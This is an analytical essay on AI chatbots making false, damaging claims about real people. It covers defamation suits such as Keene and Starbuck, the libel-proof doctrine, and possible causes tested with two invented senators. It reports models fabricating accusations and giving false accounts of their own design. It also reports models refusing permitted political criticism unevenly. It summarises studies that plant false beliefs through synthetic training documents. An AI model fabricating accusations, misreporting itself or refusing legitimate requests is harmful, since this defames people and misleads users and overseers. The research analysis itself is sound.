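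Keene's allegations are more specific. He says he complained to Google three times in May and June 2025 or shortly afterwards, and that it apologised each time and blamed an AI error. Bot Mutiny's *Keene Amends Defamation Suit Against Google* (2026) reports that his new complaint of October 14 alleges that the false life sentence in Butner, North Carolina, appeared again on June 15, 2026, nearly a year after he first complained about it. Later summaries allegedly called him a "successful drug/gun dealer" and a "former drug-dealing kingpin". These descriptions exaggerate a real drug conviction, whereas the murder claims have no basis in his record. The exaggerations are closer to what one would expect if a bad reputation makes a model careless, but they are still allegations, and Google had not answered them when Bot Mutiny reported on the filing.

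Companies can also respond by blocking a name. In late 2024, users found that ChatGPT broke off its reply whenever it was about to write "Brian Hood". The block stopped ChatGPT from repeating the bribery story, but also from telling anyone that Hood had helped expose the scandal. It also meant that a researcher who tested Hood's name that winter couldn't have learned how careful the model itself was.

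### A reputation too bad to damage

Under the "libel-proof plaintiff" doctrine, some American courts reject defamation claims from people whose reputations are already so bad that one more false statement can't do them meaningful harm. In *Cardillo v. Doubleday* (1975), a federal appeals court applied the doctrine to a habitual criminal who sued over a book that linked him to further crimes.

The narrower form of the doctrine covers only the subject on which the person's reputation is ruined. The same court used this form in 1986 against Bob Guccione, the publisher of *Penthouse*. The rival magazine *Hustler* had written that he was married and had a live-in girlfriend. He was divorced by then, but the description had been accurate for most of the previous 17 years, so the court saw little further harm in it.

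Other judges reject the idea. Antonin Scalia, then on a federal appeals court in Washington, argued in 1984 that a bad reputation can still be damaged further. His example was Benedict Arnold, who was a traitor but not a shoplifter.

Grask is unpopular but has no record of theft, so he would probably not be libel-proof against the charity accusation. Under the narrow doctrine, as in the reasoning with Bayes' rule, a record of similar conduct counts for much more than general dislike. But Bayes' rule concerns how likely the accusation is to be true, while the doctrine concerns how much harm it does if it is false. A man with ten fraud convictions may have no libel claim over an invented eleventh, but a test of factual caution should still count the eleventh as a fabrication.

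Keene's case shows why a bad record shouldn't excuse every accusation. The judge let him proceed over the statements about a life sentence and murders, but not over the statement that he "was convicted of drug trafficking", which is close to the truth even though his conviction was later expunged. Calling someone a triple murderer can still harm him even if he has a drug conviction. Neither the Walters nor the Starbuck ruling relied on the libel-proof doctrine.

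If the most notorious people are the least likely to win a defamation suit under this doctrine, fear of lawsuits gives developers less reason to prevent false statements about them than about other people. This might contribute to models being less careful with claims about notorious people, although nothing in these cases suggests that any company has acted on this incentive.

### Do the cases point to bias?

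Starbuck and Blackburn suspect political bias, but their evidence can't distinguish it from a tendency to invent accusations against all sorts of people. Their suspicion is understandable, because three of the Americans in the table are conservatives or gun-rights advocates, and Rozado found that chat models wrote less positively about public figures on the right.

Starbuck offers one comparison. He alleges that Bard wrote arguments for executing him, citing his "hateful rhetoric", but refused to argue that "AOC should be put to death for offending people" and called the statement harmful. AOC is Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez, a Democratic member of Congress. If both requests used the same words apart from the name, each in a new conversation, and the pattern held over many attempts, the difference would be good evidence of unequal treatment.

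The complaint doesn't show that. According to the complaint, Bard based its arguments on the false version of Starbuck it had already created, so the earlier conversation may have affected the answer. The complaint quotes the request about Ocasio-Cortez but not the one about Starbuck. It also reports only one example for each person, although a chatbot may refuse a request once and comply the next time. And many Americans dislike Ocasio-Cortez too, so the comparison is between two parties rather than between a disliked figure and a liked one.

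Even a perfect version of this test would not measure factual caution. Whether someone deserves to die for their opinions is a moral question, and a model that refuses to argue that they do is avoiding harm. It could refuse to write such arguments about anyone and still invent a fraud conviction for Grask. A better comparison would be to ask a model many times, in the same words, whether each person has a criminal record, and then check its answers.

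The other cases show that a model can produce a damaging falsehood without hostile coverage of its subject. Holmen was a private citizen, and Hood's part in the scandal was to his credit. *Google found responsible for AI-generated search results* describes a German case in which an AI Overview answered searches for a publisher's name and the word "scam" by saying that the company was known for dubious business practices. A Munich court found that the summary had confused the publisher and its subsidiary with other companies. It granted a preliminary injunction against Google in May 2026 (PPC Land, *Munich court holds Google liable for AI Overviews defamation*). Google is contesting the ruling (MediaPost, *Google Challenges Court Ruling Of False AI-Generated Claims*, 2026). The searches included the word "scam", which Google's autocomplete had suggested, so their wording probably influenced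 the summary more than the publisher's reputation did.

Although models also falsely accuse people without bad reputations, they may still be less careful with disliked figures. To find out, a researcher would need to compare the rate of false accusations against disliked figures with the rate against liked ones. Lawsuits provide neither rate, because they start with a false accusation and leave out everyone the model described correctly.

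People who sue are also not typical of everyone a model falsely accuses. Suppose a model invents a crime about 5% of public figures, whether liked or disliked. Among 1,000 disliked and 1,000 liked figures, it would falsely accuse 50 of each. If 10% of the disliked victims sued and only 2% of the liked ones did, there would be five lawsuits from disliked figures and one from a liked figure. The lawsuits would make the model appear to accuse disliked figures five times as often, even though it accused both groups at the same rate.

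These numbers are invented, but there are reasons to expect a difference. An activist's opponents may look for accusations and spread them, so he is more likely to find out about them. He may also have lawyers, an audience and a political reason to sue. But someone with a terrible reputation may not sue, because of the libel-proof doctrine or because a trial would revive old stories. The lawsuits could therefore exaggerate the problem for controversial activists and understate it for the people with the worst reputations.

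Settlements are even less informative, since a company may settle because it is at fault, to avoid an expensive trial or to improve relations with a critic's allies. Starbuck sued Meta in April 2025 over its chatbot's claim that he had taken part in the Capitol riot (Parvini, 2025, *Robby Starbuck files defamation lawsuit against Meta*). After they settled in August, he began advising the company on AI bias. techyes' *Anti diversity activist Robby Starbuck is suing Google now* says the exact terms are unknown and suggests that Meta was also trying to calm anger on the right.

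The way the accusations arose also limits what the cases can show about hostile coverage. Reason's *Large Libel Models Strike Again*, a post about a Utah man's lawsuit over invented sex-crime allegations, notes that plaintiffs in these cases usually say the AI made up the accusation rather than repeating a false one from the web. If so, the models didn't simply copy their claims from hostile articles. Such articles might still make an invented accusation more likely, but the court documents don't show how much hostile text about anyone the models had processed.

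### Statements by Gemini about itself

Starbuck's most dramatic evidence comes from Google's models. His complaint says that Gemini "admitted" that Google had deliberately engineered it to damage people its executives disagree with politically. Gemini also described itself as having a dangerous tendency to fabricate claims about him, according to the ABA Journal's *Google's AI platforms spread 'radioactive lies' about conservative activist, suit says*. One of Google's models gave "approximately 2,843,917" as the number of users who had received false information about him.

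These statements are weak evidence because a model produces them in the same way as the false accusations, by generating a likely continuation of the conversation. Training doesn't normally give it a record of what executives wanted or why engineers made a change. A chatbot also doesn't ordinarily have access to logs of other people's conversations, so the figure of 2,843,917 was probably another invention. Its precision is not good evidence that it was measured, since Gemma's false stories also included specific details such as dates and police investigations.

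At least one of the supposed admissions was false by Starbuck's own account. When he asked Bard whether it had ever lied about him, the reply was that it had, and that Google had acknowledged the error and apologised. Starbuck says in his complaint that Google did neither. Gemma likewise produced an admission that it had fabricated the accusations of sexual abuse, but then generated the claim that the women, who were also made up, had really complained about mistreatment at work.

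The questions may also have encouraged the answers. GPT-4o often accepted false premises in the German study by Lachenmaier and colleagues, and a user who asks why a chatbot was designed to lie has already suggested that it was. Suppose, for illustration, that a chatbot would say it was politically engineered 80% of the time if that were true and 60% of the time if it were false. That answer would multiply the odds of political engineering by only 4/3, raising a probability of 1% to about 1.3%.

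Gemini's statement that it tends to fabricate claims about Starbuck is more plausible than its claim about the executives, because Starbuck had many false answers as evidence. But a model with those answers in its conversation has no better evidence than a person reading them. The statement also doesn't show whether the tendency comes from hostile training text, a common name, leading questions or ordinary guessing.

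Volokh calls the admissions "red herrings" and doubts that they are evidence of the facts at all. Adams was more cautious about dismissing them. She wrote that, without evidence about Gemini's abilities, she couldn't rule out that it could examine its own programming and had correctly reported what it found. Her caution follows from the generous standard at this stage of a lawsuit, and she left room to reconsider the statement once both sides have exchanged evidence.

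Google's training instructions, internal tests and staff messages would be far better evidence of deliberate engineering. The claim that Gemini is especially prone to fabricate about Starbuck is easier to check from outside the company. A tester could show Gemini the same number of false statements about a popular senator like Quillane and ask whether it tends to make things up about her. If Gemini answers yes as readily as it did for Starbuck, its answer about him is not evidence that it treats him differently.

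## How could a bad reputation change what a model says about a person?

Chatbots' explanations of their own false answers are poor evidence, so any account of the causes has to be based on how developers train models and on experiments with those models. Five mechanisms could make a model more likely to produce or accept a damaging claim about Senator Grask than about Senator Quillane. Several can act at once, and AI companies' safety rules may have the opposite effect.

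In the table, "suggested" means individual cases or similar experiments point to the mechanism, and "conjectured" means it is plausible but has no direct evidence. None of the experiments compared disliked figures with liked ones.

| Mechanism | How it would work | Status for damaging claims about people |
|---|---|---|
| Association | The name often appears near accusations, so further accusations become likelier | Suggested by individual cases |
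| Absorbed rumours | The model learns a specific false story from its training text | Shown for an accusation against unnamed people, suggested for named ones |
| Recognition | A familiar name makes the model less likely to abstain | Shown for athletes, films, cities and songs, conjectured for accusations |
| Guessing | Training rewards a guess over an abstention, and the likeliest guess about a disliked figure is often a bad one | Models do invent accusations, but a harsher lean for disliked figures is conjectured |
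| Conversation | Hostile earlier messages, or a hostile user, affect the answer | Conjectured |

### Association

When a model predicts the next word, a person's name is part of the text it goes by. If Grask's critics often call him "crooked" or demand investigations, words about wrongdoing become likelier after his name, even if no investigation has ever found anything. Suppose a model has started a sentence about what one of the senators did in 2019. With invented probabilities, it might continue as follows:

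| Continuation | Quillane | Grask |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary work, such as a vote or a speech | 80% | 72% |
| Praise or an award | 18% | 8% |
| An accusation of wrongdoing | 2% | 20% |

Once the model has written that Grask faced an accusation, the accusation is part of the text it has to continue. If it mentions an accusation in 20% of its answers about Grask and 2% of those about Quillane, and then adds a conviction 30% of the time for him and 10% of the time for her, it would say he was convicted in 6% of answers and she was in 0.2%. He would be 10 times as likely as her to be described as accused, and 30 times as likely to be described as convicted. The model can then easily add a court, a year and a sum of money, because real reports of convictions usually include them.

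These probabilities reflect how often people write something, so they rise with every copied story, even if the copy adds no evidence. Sometimes the association is right, as when a model links Richard Nixon with a cover-up.

A model can also associate a name with a topic when the person hasn't been blamed for anything. Henderson, Hashimoto and Lemley (2023), in *Where's the Liability in Harmful AI Speech?*, report that ChatGPT 3.5 falsely said Mark Lemley, a Stanford law professor, had been found liable for misappropriating trade secrets. They suggest that the model connected his name with trade secrets, which he has written academic articles about, and then with the offence. The case of Brian Hood, the whistleblower who ChatGPT falsely said had been imprisoned for bribery, fits the same pattern. Neither man was disliked. These cases are only suggestive, because nobody checked, for instance,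 whether ChatGPT accused law professors in other fields of different offences.

The harmless details that models invent about a person also tend to fit that person. For *MonperrusBench* (Monperrus, 2026), the software researcher Martin Monperrus asked about thirty models for his own biography. The wrong answers included universities he never attended, awards he never won and software that other people wrote. These are all plausible for a professor, and none of the errors he lists is an accusation. A model that fills gaps in a scandal-ridden biography the same way might add another scandal. Thirteen models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5, made no errors, but Monperrus used only one prompt, and they might have made some with different wording.

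A name may carry a general tone as well as a topic. Venkatesh (2026), in *Negative Before Positive*, gave three small models sentences that differed only in whether the user had received good, bad or neutral news, such as being accepted or rejected by a PhD programme. A model processes text in a series of steps called layers. Bad news affected the reply most strongly 14 to 27% of the way through the layers, and good news 53 to 66% of the way through. Adding the internal pattern for good news to neutral sentences made warmer replies more likely.

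So tone can affect an answer somewhat independently of its subject. If Grask's name sets off a similar pattern for bad news, a model might lean towards alleging wrongdoing of every kind. The experiment tested nothing close to this, since its sentences involved no public figures and no questions of fact. The early peak for bad news may only mean that words like "rejected" are easy to spot, so it doesn't show that bad news has more influence.

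### Absorbed rumours

A model can also learn a particular false story from its training text. Kalai and colleagues call this "garbage in, garbage out" and list it as a cause of false answers. If hundreds of websites repeat an accusation against Grask, it has as much support in the training text as a well-known fact.

In *Misinformation Without Triggers*, Tian and Rizoiu (2026) tested this with a real rumour about crime. During Australia's 2019–20 bushfires, Facebook posts said that police in New South Wales had arrested more than 180 people for arson. In fact, police had taken legal action, sometimes just a caution, against 183 people for various fire-related offences, and had charged 24 over fires they allegedly lit on purpose.

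The researchers trained nine copies of a small model: three on the false posts, three on corrected versions of them and three on neutral text. (The model was apparently Qwen2.5-1.5B, although the main text calls it Qwen3.5.) They then gave each copy 12 prompts, such as a request for a short news brief, so there were 36 answers for each kind of text. None of the prompts contained the rumour, and ten didn't mention arson.

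A claim of arson arrests appeared in 15 of the 36 answers from copies trained on the false posts, compared with three from copies trained on corrected posts and one from copies trained on neutral text. Only seven of the 15 false answers put the number of arrests at 183. Others gave 13, 18 or 133.

In a second experiment, Tian and Rizoiu varied the number and the legal wording separately. When the training passages reported arson arrests, the copies asserted such arrests in 7 of 12 answers when the number given was 24 and in 8 of 12 when it was 183. When the passages described charges over allegedly deliberate fires, no answer asserted arson arrests, even if the number was inflated. The arson claims therefore came from the legal wording rather than the number. Similarly, an article about Grask that gets every date and dollar amount right could still teach a model that he stole the money if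 it says "stole" where the evidence supports only "allegedly misused".

The arson experiment shows that a model can learn the core of a rumour and still vary details such as the numbers. Gemma's stories about Robby Starbuck look invented because their details differed each time, but that variation alone doesn't rule out a rumour the model had learned.

This is the closest evidence that models absorb rumours about people, but the posts accused an anonymous group, so nobody's reputation was involved. False passages also made up 1.76% of the extra training, whereas text about even a notorious senator is a minute share of ordinary pretraining.

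Claims that a model has absorbed can be hard to correct. In *Believe It or Not*, Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) trained Llama 3.3 70B separately on each of 24 false claims. For each claim, they used 40,000 generated documents that treated it as true, mixed with an equal number of ordinary web pages. The claims ranged from the plausible, such as that the golfer Dustin Johnson turned down a move to the LIV Golf league in 2022, to the absurd, such as that gravity follows an inverse cube law.

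The researchers then warned the model that its recent training had included something false and told it to answer from common sense. They also had another model argue against the claim for four rounds. The plausible claims mostly survived both tests, while the absurd ones survived less often. When the researchers put a claim in the prompt instead of training the model on it, the model often abandoned it under pressure. A user's false story about Grask should therefore be easier to correct than one the model learned in training, and a false story about a plausible fraud should be harder to correct than one about a far-fetched plot.

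After heavy training on one claim, the model also tended to mention it in answers to unrelated questions, unless the researchers both added the web pages and put a special label on the false documents. A much-repeated accusation might similarly appear in an answer about Grask's voting record, though a single rumour rarely dominates pretraining as the claim dominated training here.

It is less clear whether an absorbed claim affects other tasks. The models in Slocum and colleagues' experiments used the false facts widely. One that had been taught to bake cakes at 450°F instead of 350°F used the higher temperature when writing code for a smart oven. Tian and Rizoiu found a weaker effect when they taught eight models false capital cities. The models preferred the false capital in at least 95.8% of direct comparisons, but in a guessing game that relied on the same facts, the training raised the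 share of false choices by only 1.7 to 14.4 percentage points. A model might therefore repeat the charity story when asked about it but ignore it when suggesting speakers for a veterans' dinner.

### Can a debunked rumour leave a trace?

A fact-check headed "No, Grask didn't take the veterans' money" puts his name next to the charity and the theft, and only "No" and "didn't" reverse the claim. Training on it makes a model more likely to produce all these words together. It also makes the denial more likely, so what the model says depends on how strongly it associates the denial with the claim. The more famous the person, the more fact-checks a rumour attracts, but also the more jokes, quotations and angry replies, which often leave the denial out.

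The corrected posts in the arson experiment don't settle this. They led to three false assertions, compared with one for neutral text, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The posts also replaced the false claim with an accurate one, whereas a typical fact-check repeats the false claim to reject it.

Late corrections may be a bigger problem, because the original articles stay online and can remain in the training text. *Can Scientific Claims Be Removed from Large Language Models?* (2026) gives an example in which OLMo-3-7B-Instruct, an open model, answers confidently without properly accounting for later corrections or retractions in the scientific record. Similarly, if a newspaper quietly corrects its story about Grask after a month, a model could still repeat the original claim.

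A falsehood that a model has learned also does not necessarily fade as training moves on to other subjects. In one of Tian and Rizoiu's tests, further training that left out the affected countries increased the number of prompts answered with a false capital from 121 to 146 out of 165. Training on the true capitals did suppress the false answers.

Moderately popular false claims may be a greater danger than famous rumours. Kalai and colleagues note that post-training reduces common misconceptions and conspiracy theories, and developers are much more likely to notice a false story that millions of people have heard. Claims repeated on a few hundred hostile websites, but never important enough for anyone to check, could be the most likely to survive, which would put Grask at more risk than a president.

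A model could absorb more falsehoods about disliked figures just because people write more false accusations about them. Suppose a model absorbs 5% of widely repeated rumours, and there are 40 damaging ones about Grask and four about Quillane. On average, it would absorb two about Grask and 0.2 about Quillane, even though it learned from both sets in the same way. The same process should make it absorb more false stories of heroism about Quillane than about Grask.

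### Recognition

Alternatively, a bad reputation may matter only because it makes a person well known. A model that recognises a name may answer even if it has learned nothing about the matter in question.

The best evidence comes from Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2025), in *Do I Know This Entity?* They studied two versions of Google's Gemma 2 and repeated the work on Llama 3.1 8B. To look inside the models, they used sparse autoencoders, programs that break a model's internal activity into many separate features, only a few of which are active at once. They asked the models about basketball players, films, cities and songs. If a model got at least two facts about something right, they counted it as known, and if it got all of them wrong, as unknown. They then looked for features that tell the two apart, using the score

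$$s_{\text{known}} = f_{\text{known}} - f_{\text{unknown}}$$

where each f is the share of known or unknown names on which the feature is active. A feature that was active on 90% of known names and 5% of unknown ones would score 0.85. Subtracting the other way round finds features for unfamiliar names. Some features worked across all four categories. The one for unfamiliar names responded to "Michael Joordan" but not to "Michael Jordan".

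These features affect whether the model answers. When Ferrando and colleagues strengthened the unfamiliar-name feature in the smaller Gemma model, it declined to answer almost all of 100 questions about unknown names in each category. It even declined to give the birthplace of the basketball star LeBron James. When they removed the feature's influence, the model declined far less often. Strengthening the familiar-name feature had a smaller effect, but it could still make the model fabricate an answer. The model normally declined to say when a made-up player called Wilson Brown was born, but after the change it described him as a baseball player born on August 1, 1994.

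One explanation is that post-training makes "I don't know" the default answer to questions about people, and that recognising the name switches this default off. This works well when the model also knows the answer, as with LeBron James's birthplace, but fails when it has seen the name thousands of times and never the answer, as with a senator's minor legal troubles. A model could then be more likely to make false claims about a famous senator than about an unknown councillor, whether or not the senator is liked.

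This mechanism doesn't depend on hostility, so if Quillane and Grask are equally familiar to the model, it should fabricate equally often about both. But some people are famous mainly for one disgrace, and their names may be much more familiar to the model than anything else about their lives. Recognizing such a name could stop the model from abstaining, while associations with the disgrace supply the content of its guess. That combination is conjecture. Ferrando and colleagues tested no politicians or accusations, and the signal they added was about twice as strong as the model's normal activity in those layers. The effects were also weaker in the larger Gemma model and in Llama.

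### Guessing

Recognition affects whether a model answers at all, and so does the way developers score its answers. Kalai and colleagues compare models to students who guess on an exam because a blank earns nothing. If a test gives one point for a correct answer and none for anything else, even a guess with a 5% chance of being right scores better on average than "I don't know." Nine of the ten popular tests they reviewed grade answers only as right or wrong and give no credit for abstaining. Developers who tune a model to do well on such tests will tend to produce one that guesses.

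This doesn't by itself explain a caution gap. Few senators have a fraud conviction, so a model tuned to score well should answer "no" when asked whether Grask or Quillane has one. The problem arises when the most likely answer differs between them. Imagine that an ethics committee investigated and cleared both, but the result appeared only in one local newspaper that wasn't in the model's training data. From the general tone of the coverage, the model gives a 60% probability that the committee reprimanded Grask and a 30% probability that it reprimanded Quillane.

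If the model always gives the likelier answer, it will report a reprimand for Grask and a clean result for Quillane every time. A 30-point difference in its estimated probabilities of a reprimand becomes a 100-point difference in how often it reports one. Both guesses make sense under right-or-wrong grading, with expected scores of 0.6 for Grask and 0.7 for Quillane. If the grader deducted nine points for each mistake, one of the penalties that Kalai and colleagues propose, guessing would raise the expected score only at probabilities above 90%, so the model would do better to abstain about both senators.

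Post-training can also make a model's confidence less reliable. OpenAI charts reprinted by Kalai and colleagues show that GPT-4's probabilities on multiple-choice questions closely matched its accuracy before reinforcement learning, a form of post-training that rewards good answers, but matched it less well afterwards. If this also happens with accusations, a model could state a moderate suspicion about Grask as fact. The charts cover ordinary test questions, so they don't show whether the loss of reliability is greater for hostile guesses than for friendly ones.

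### Earlier messages and hostile users

The mechanisms described so far depend on what the model learned in training, but the conversation might also matter. A user who has been asking about corrupt politicians might get a different answer about Grask from someone who asks about him first.

Temkit (2026), in *AMEL*, tested whether a model's earlier verdicts affect its later ones. Twelve models judged whether computer code was ready for use, online comments were appropriate and meals were healthy. They judged each item either in a new conversation or after 5 to 50 earlier questions whose answers were mostly "yes", mostly "no" or evenly mixed. The models' most common verdict changed in about 15% of the comparisons. Five earlier questions had roughly the same effect as fifty, and verdicts shifted about twice as much on items where a model was undecided as on the others.

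Mostly negative histories shifted verdicts 1.52 times as much as mostly positive ones. That seems to support the idea that hostility in a conversation is especially influential, but the direction of the shift is unclear. For the negative histories, Temkit defined the score as

$$\text{shift} = P(\text{no}\mid\text{history}) - P(\text{no}\mid\text{no history})$$

and the average was −0.113. Taken literally, this means that the models answered "no" about 11 percentage points less often after a run of "no" answers, whereas the paper describes the result as a push towards "no". In a follow-up that measured the probability of the first word of the reply, two models became likelier to answer "yes" after both kinds of history. The ratio of 1.52 compares only the sizes of the shifts, so it doesn't depend on their direction. But the study can't be taken as evidence that a hostile conversation makes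 later judgements harsher. Code and meals are also poor stand-ins for senators.

Temkit deliberately left out users' opinions, which could have a separate effect. According to research summarised in *The System Hallucination Scale (SHS)* (2026), human raters tend to prefer answers that agree with them. A model trained on such ratings can learn to agree with users even when they have the facts wrong. This may also be why GPT-4o tends to accept false premises about German parties. A user who writes "We all know Grask is a thief, so what did he do with the veterans' money?" both states an opinion and takes the theft for granted.

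Agreement with users could produce a gap between the senators even if the model treats their names identically. Suppose it accepts a false accusation 30% of the time from a hostile user and 10% of the time from anyone else. If 70% of the people who ask about Grask are hostile to him, and 20% of those who ask about Quillane are hostile to her, the acceptance rates are

$$0.7\times 30\% + 0.3\times 10\% = 24\% \qquad\text{and}\qquad 0.2\times 30\% + 0.8\times 10\% = 14\%$$

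Records of real conversations would show a gap of ten percentage points, but swapping the names in a neutral question would show none. Both results would be correct, and Grask would still be worse off in practice.

### Telling the mechanisms apart

Quillane and Grask are invented, so a researcher could decide exactly what a model learns about them. The researcher would train copies of an open model, each on different text about Grask but the same amount of it, and then ask each copy many times what legal trouble he has been in.

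| Text about Grask | Likely result | Mechanism it would support |
|---|---|---|
| Neutral reports of his work | Fewer abstentions, with invented awards as well as invented crimes | Recognition |
| Reports that he exposed a charity fraud | Invented charity fraud by Grask himself | Association with a topic |
| Insults that contain no accusations | Invented wrongdoing of many kinds | Association with a tone |
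| The false charity story | The same story again and again, with changing sums and dates | Absorbed rumour |
| Fact-checks that reject the charity story | The same story, but less often | A trace left by debunking |

A researcher needs the copy trained on neutral reports to distinguish the effect of hostility from the effect of familiarity alone. The copy that learned about Grask the whistleblower would help with cases like Hood's and Lemley's, where the text linked a name with a crime without blaming the person.

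Outsiders can't retrain a commercial model in this way, but they can test it on real people for whom the explanations predict different results. In the name-swap study of politicians, models gave the anti-mafia judge Giovanni Falcone some of the most favourable labels, yet much of the text about him concerns Mafia crimes. If false accusations come from the topics of the text about a person, models should invent Mafia offences for Falcone more often than for an equally famous and popular judge who handled divorces. If they come from the tone of that text, models should make unusually few false accusations against him.

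A tester could also use follow-up questions to help distinguish an absorbed rumour from a guess. After the model makes an accusation, the tester would tell it to check the claim critically, then ask about it again in a new conversation. Slocum and colleagues' results suggest that the model should often stand by a plausible story it learned in training and repeat it in the new conversation. Guesses should be less stable, and the model should make fewer of them if it is told that a wrong answer loses nine points and an abstention loses none. This test wouldn't always work, because a strong association could also lead the model to make the same guess repeatedly.

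The conversation's effects are the easiest to isolate, because the tester can change the messages without changing the model. The tester should make the earlier messages hostile to other people in one version and friendly in another, and keep the question about the senator the same. In a separate version, the user should express contempt for the senator before asking. If agreement with the user is the cause, a user who despises Quillane should get an equally careless answer about her.

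## Would the AI companies' rules and bias tests catch the problem?

Under AI companies' rules, models should be careful with damaging claims about people. But the bias tests published by OpenAI and Anthropic would probably miss a model that made more false accusations against Senator Grask than against Senator Quillane. Both tests measure whether a model treats political views evenly, not whether its statements about a person are true.

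### What the rules ask for

OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), a public document on how its models should behave, lists "sharing inaccurate and potentially damaging information about a person" among the errors the company wants to reduce. Models should not mislead users or third parties, and the facts in an answer should stay the same however the user phrases the question. Someone who calls Grask a thief should therefore get the same facts about him as someone who doesn't. An update in August 2026 clarified how models should handle "false or unsupported premises", according to OpenAI's *Model Release Notes*. A question about why Grask took the charity's money contains such a premise.

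OpenAI also ranks the possible answers to a question. A confident right answer is best, followed by a hedged right answer, no answer, a hedged wrong answer and, worst of all, a confident wrong answer. This order encourages caution, but it doesn't settle how sure a model should be before it states an accusation as fact. Suppose the five outcomes score 2, 1, 0, −1 and −2. If an accusation has probability p of being true, the expected scores are

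$$\text{state it flatly: } 4p-2 \qquad \text{hedge: } 2p-1 \qquad \text{abstain: } 0$$

and the flat statement is the best choice whenever p is above 50%. If a confident wrong answer scores −18 instead, the order of the five outcomes is the same, but a flat statement beats a hedge only when p is above about 94%. A model could use the first set of scores for Grask and the second for Quillane without breaking the ranking, though it would hardly be objective, which OpenAI also requires.

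The advice on when to hedge has a similar gap. OpenAI wants models to express more uncertainty when a wrong answer would do the user more harm, but a false accusation mainly hurts the senator. In the same passage, OpenAI also calls for extra caution when mistakes could have serious real-world consequences, which might well include a ruined career. This advice is only a "guideline", the weakest of OpenAI's five levels of instruction, so a request can override it by implication. A user who asks for a punchy attack speech might override it without mentioning accuracy.

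Anthropic's *Measuring political bias in Claude* (2025) sets similar aims. Claude should keep its facts accurate on any topic, prefer neutral terms and avoid unsolicited political opinions. Anthropic puts these aims in Claude's system prompt, the instructions a model receives before a conversation starts. It also uses reinforcement learning to reward answers that fit a list of character traits. The seven traits it published as examples mostly concern opinions, persuasion and tone. One is to answer so that nobody could identify Claude as conservative or liberal, but a model could do that and still invent a fraud conviction for Grask in neutral language. In its constitution, a longer statement of how Claude should act, Anthropic also asks Claude to be truthful and to match its confidence to the evidence.

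Neither company promises that its models always follow these rules. OpenAI calls the Model Spec a "north star" and acknowledges in the document that its models don't yet fully reflect it. Anthropic warns that a system prompt is not foolproof.

In July 2025, President Trump signed an executive order, *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government*, which told federal agencies to buy only language models that are truthful and ideologically neutral. The order's definition of truthfulness includes acknowledging uncertainty when reliable information is incomplete or contradictory, so a model that stated a doubtful accusation as fact would fall short. The White House budget office issued guidance for agencies that December. The main objection is that the order lets the government decide what counts as neutral, and the government has already made one political choice by naming diversity, equity and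 inclusion as an example of dogma.

### Attacks, praise and refusals

A rule against damaging information covers a false accusation of fraud but not a false claim that someone won an award, which may be why GPT-4o was more consistent about attacks on world leaders than about praise. If a developer enforces the rule equally for every name, it should reduce the difference in how careful the model is with damaging claims about different people, but the model might still credit Quillane with medals she never won.

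Models don't protect every name equally, though, at least when users ask them to write political criticism. In March 2026, researchers for the Oversight Board's *Are LLMs Stifling Political Speech?* sent ten models requests about ten countries and territories. Meta set up the Board to review its content moderation decisions, and one of the ten models was Meta's. Five of the places (Cambodia, China, Saudi Arabia, Thailand and Turkey) actively punish criticism of the authorities, and the other five (Chile, Japan, Taiwan, the United Kingdom and the United States) don't. For each place, the researchers asked about a named leader, a high office, a governing institution and the government in general. They repeated each request five times and collected 13,524 responses.

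Two of the seven requests were for a critical protest flyer and a satirical poem. On average, the models refused 14% of these requests about the permissive places and 34% of those about the restrictive ones. The averages hide large differences between models:

| Model | Refused, permissive places | Refused, restrictive places |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 0% | 0% |
| Grok 4 Fast | 0% | 0% |
| GPT-5.2 | 23% | 24% |
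| Llama 4 Maverick | 0% | 30% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 1% | 30% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 4% | 30% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 7% | 35% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 16% | 59% |

Restrictive laws don't fully explain the refusals. Taiwan protects free speech well but had the fifth-highest refusal rate of the ten, above one of the restrictive countries, and the two Claude models refused requests about it most often. Perhaps models avoid politically sensitive subjects as well as criticism that is illegal somewhere. GPT-5.2 treated both groups almost identically but still refused nearly a quarter of the requests, even though under OpenAI's rules a model should never avoid a topic just because it is controversial.

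The results for named leaders come closest to a name swap. This table shows how many of five requested protest flyers each model failed to write:

| Leader | Claude Sonnet 4 | Gemini 3 Pro | Llama 4 Maverick |
|---|---|---|---|
| Donald Trump | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| King Charles III | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Gabriel Boric (Chile) | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Shigeru Ishiba (Japan) | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Lai Ching-te (Taiwan) | 4 | 0 | 0 |
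| Recep Tayyip Erdoğan (Turkey) | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| Mohammed bin Salman (Saudi Arabia) | 5 | 4 | 1 |
| Xi Jinping (China) | 5 | 3 | 5 |
| King Vajiralongkorn (Thailand) | 5 | 4 | 5 |

These refusals don't match the models' opinions of the leaders. Trump had the lowest average score in the 2026 audit of politicians, yet all three models wrote every flyer against him. Llama 4 Maverick refused every flyer about Xi, but it said no whenever it gave a yes-or-no opinion on whether to support a government or leader from a restrictive country. A model can apparently have a low opinion of a leader and still protect that leader by refusing, so safety training might protect some disliked figures more than liked ones and leave other disliked figures with very little protection.

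The Board scored whether models complied, not whether the flyers were accurate. Uneven refusals could still lead to uneven numbers of false accusations, even if a model is equally careful whenever it does write something. If r is the refusal rate and f is the share of finished texts that contain an invented crime, then

$$\text{false accusations per request} = (1-r)\times f$$

If f were 10% for everyone, a made-up figure, Claude Sonnet 4 would make 8.4 false accusations per 100 requests about the permissive places and 4.1 per 100 about the restrictive ones.

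The models' explanations didn't help find the cause. Claude Sonnet 4 refused a request for a flyer about Erdoğan, citing a rule against protest material on any political figure, but showed no sign of this rule when the subject was Trump. The Board warns that such explanations are unreliable, as Gemini's accounts of its own design were in the Starbuck case. The Board couldn't tell whether the difference came from the training text, post-training or deliberate restrictions. All the requests were in English, and the researchers switched off the cloud platforms' extra safety filters, so users of ordinary chatbots may see a different pattern.

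When the researchers asked for opinions instead of flyers and poems, the models refused 41% of the time for both groups. When the requested material referred to violence, they refused 94% of the time for permissive places and 92% for restrictive ones. A company that tested only these requests would have found almost no difference.

### OpenAI's test

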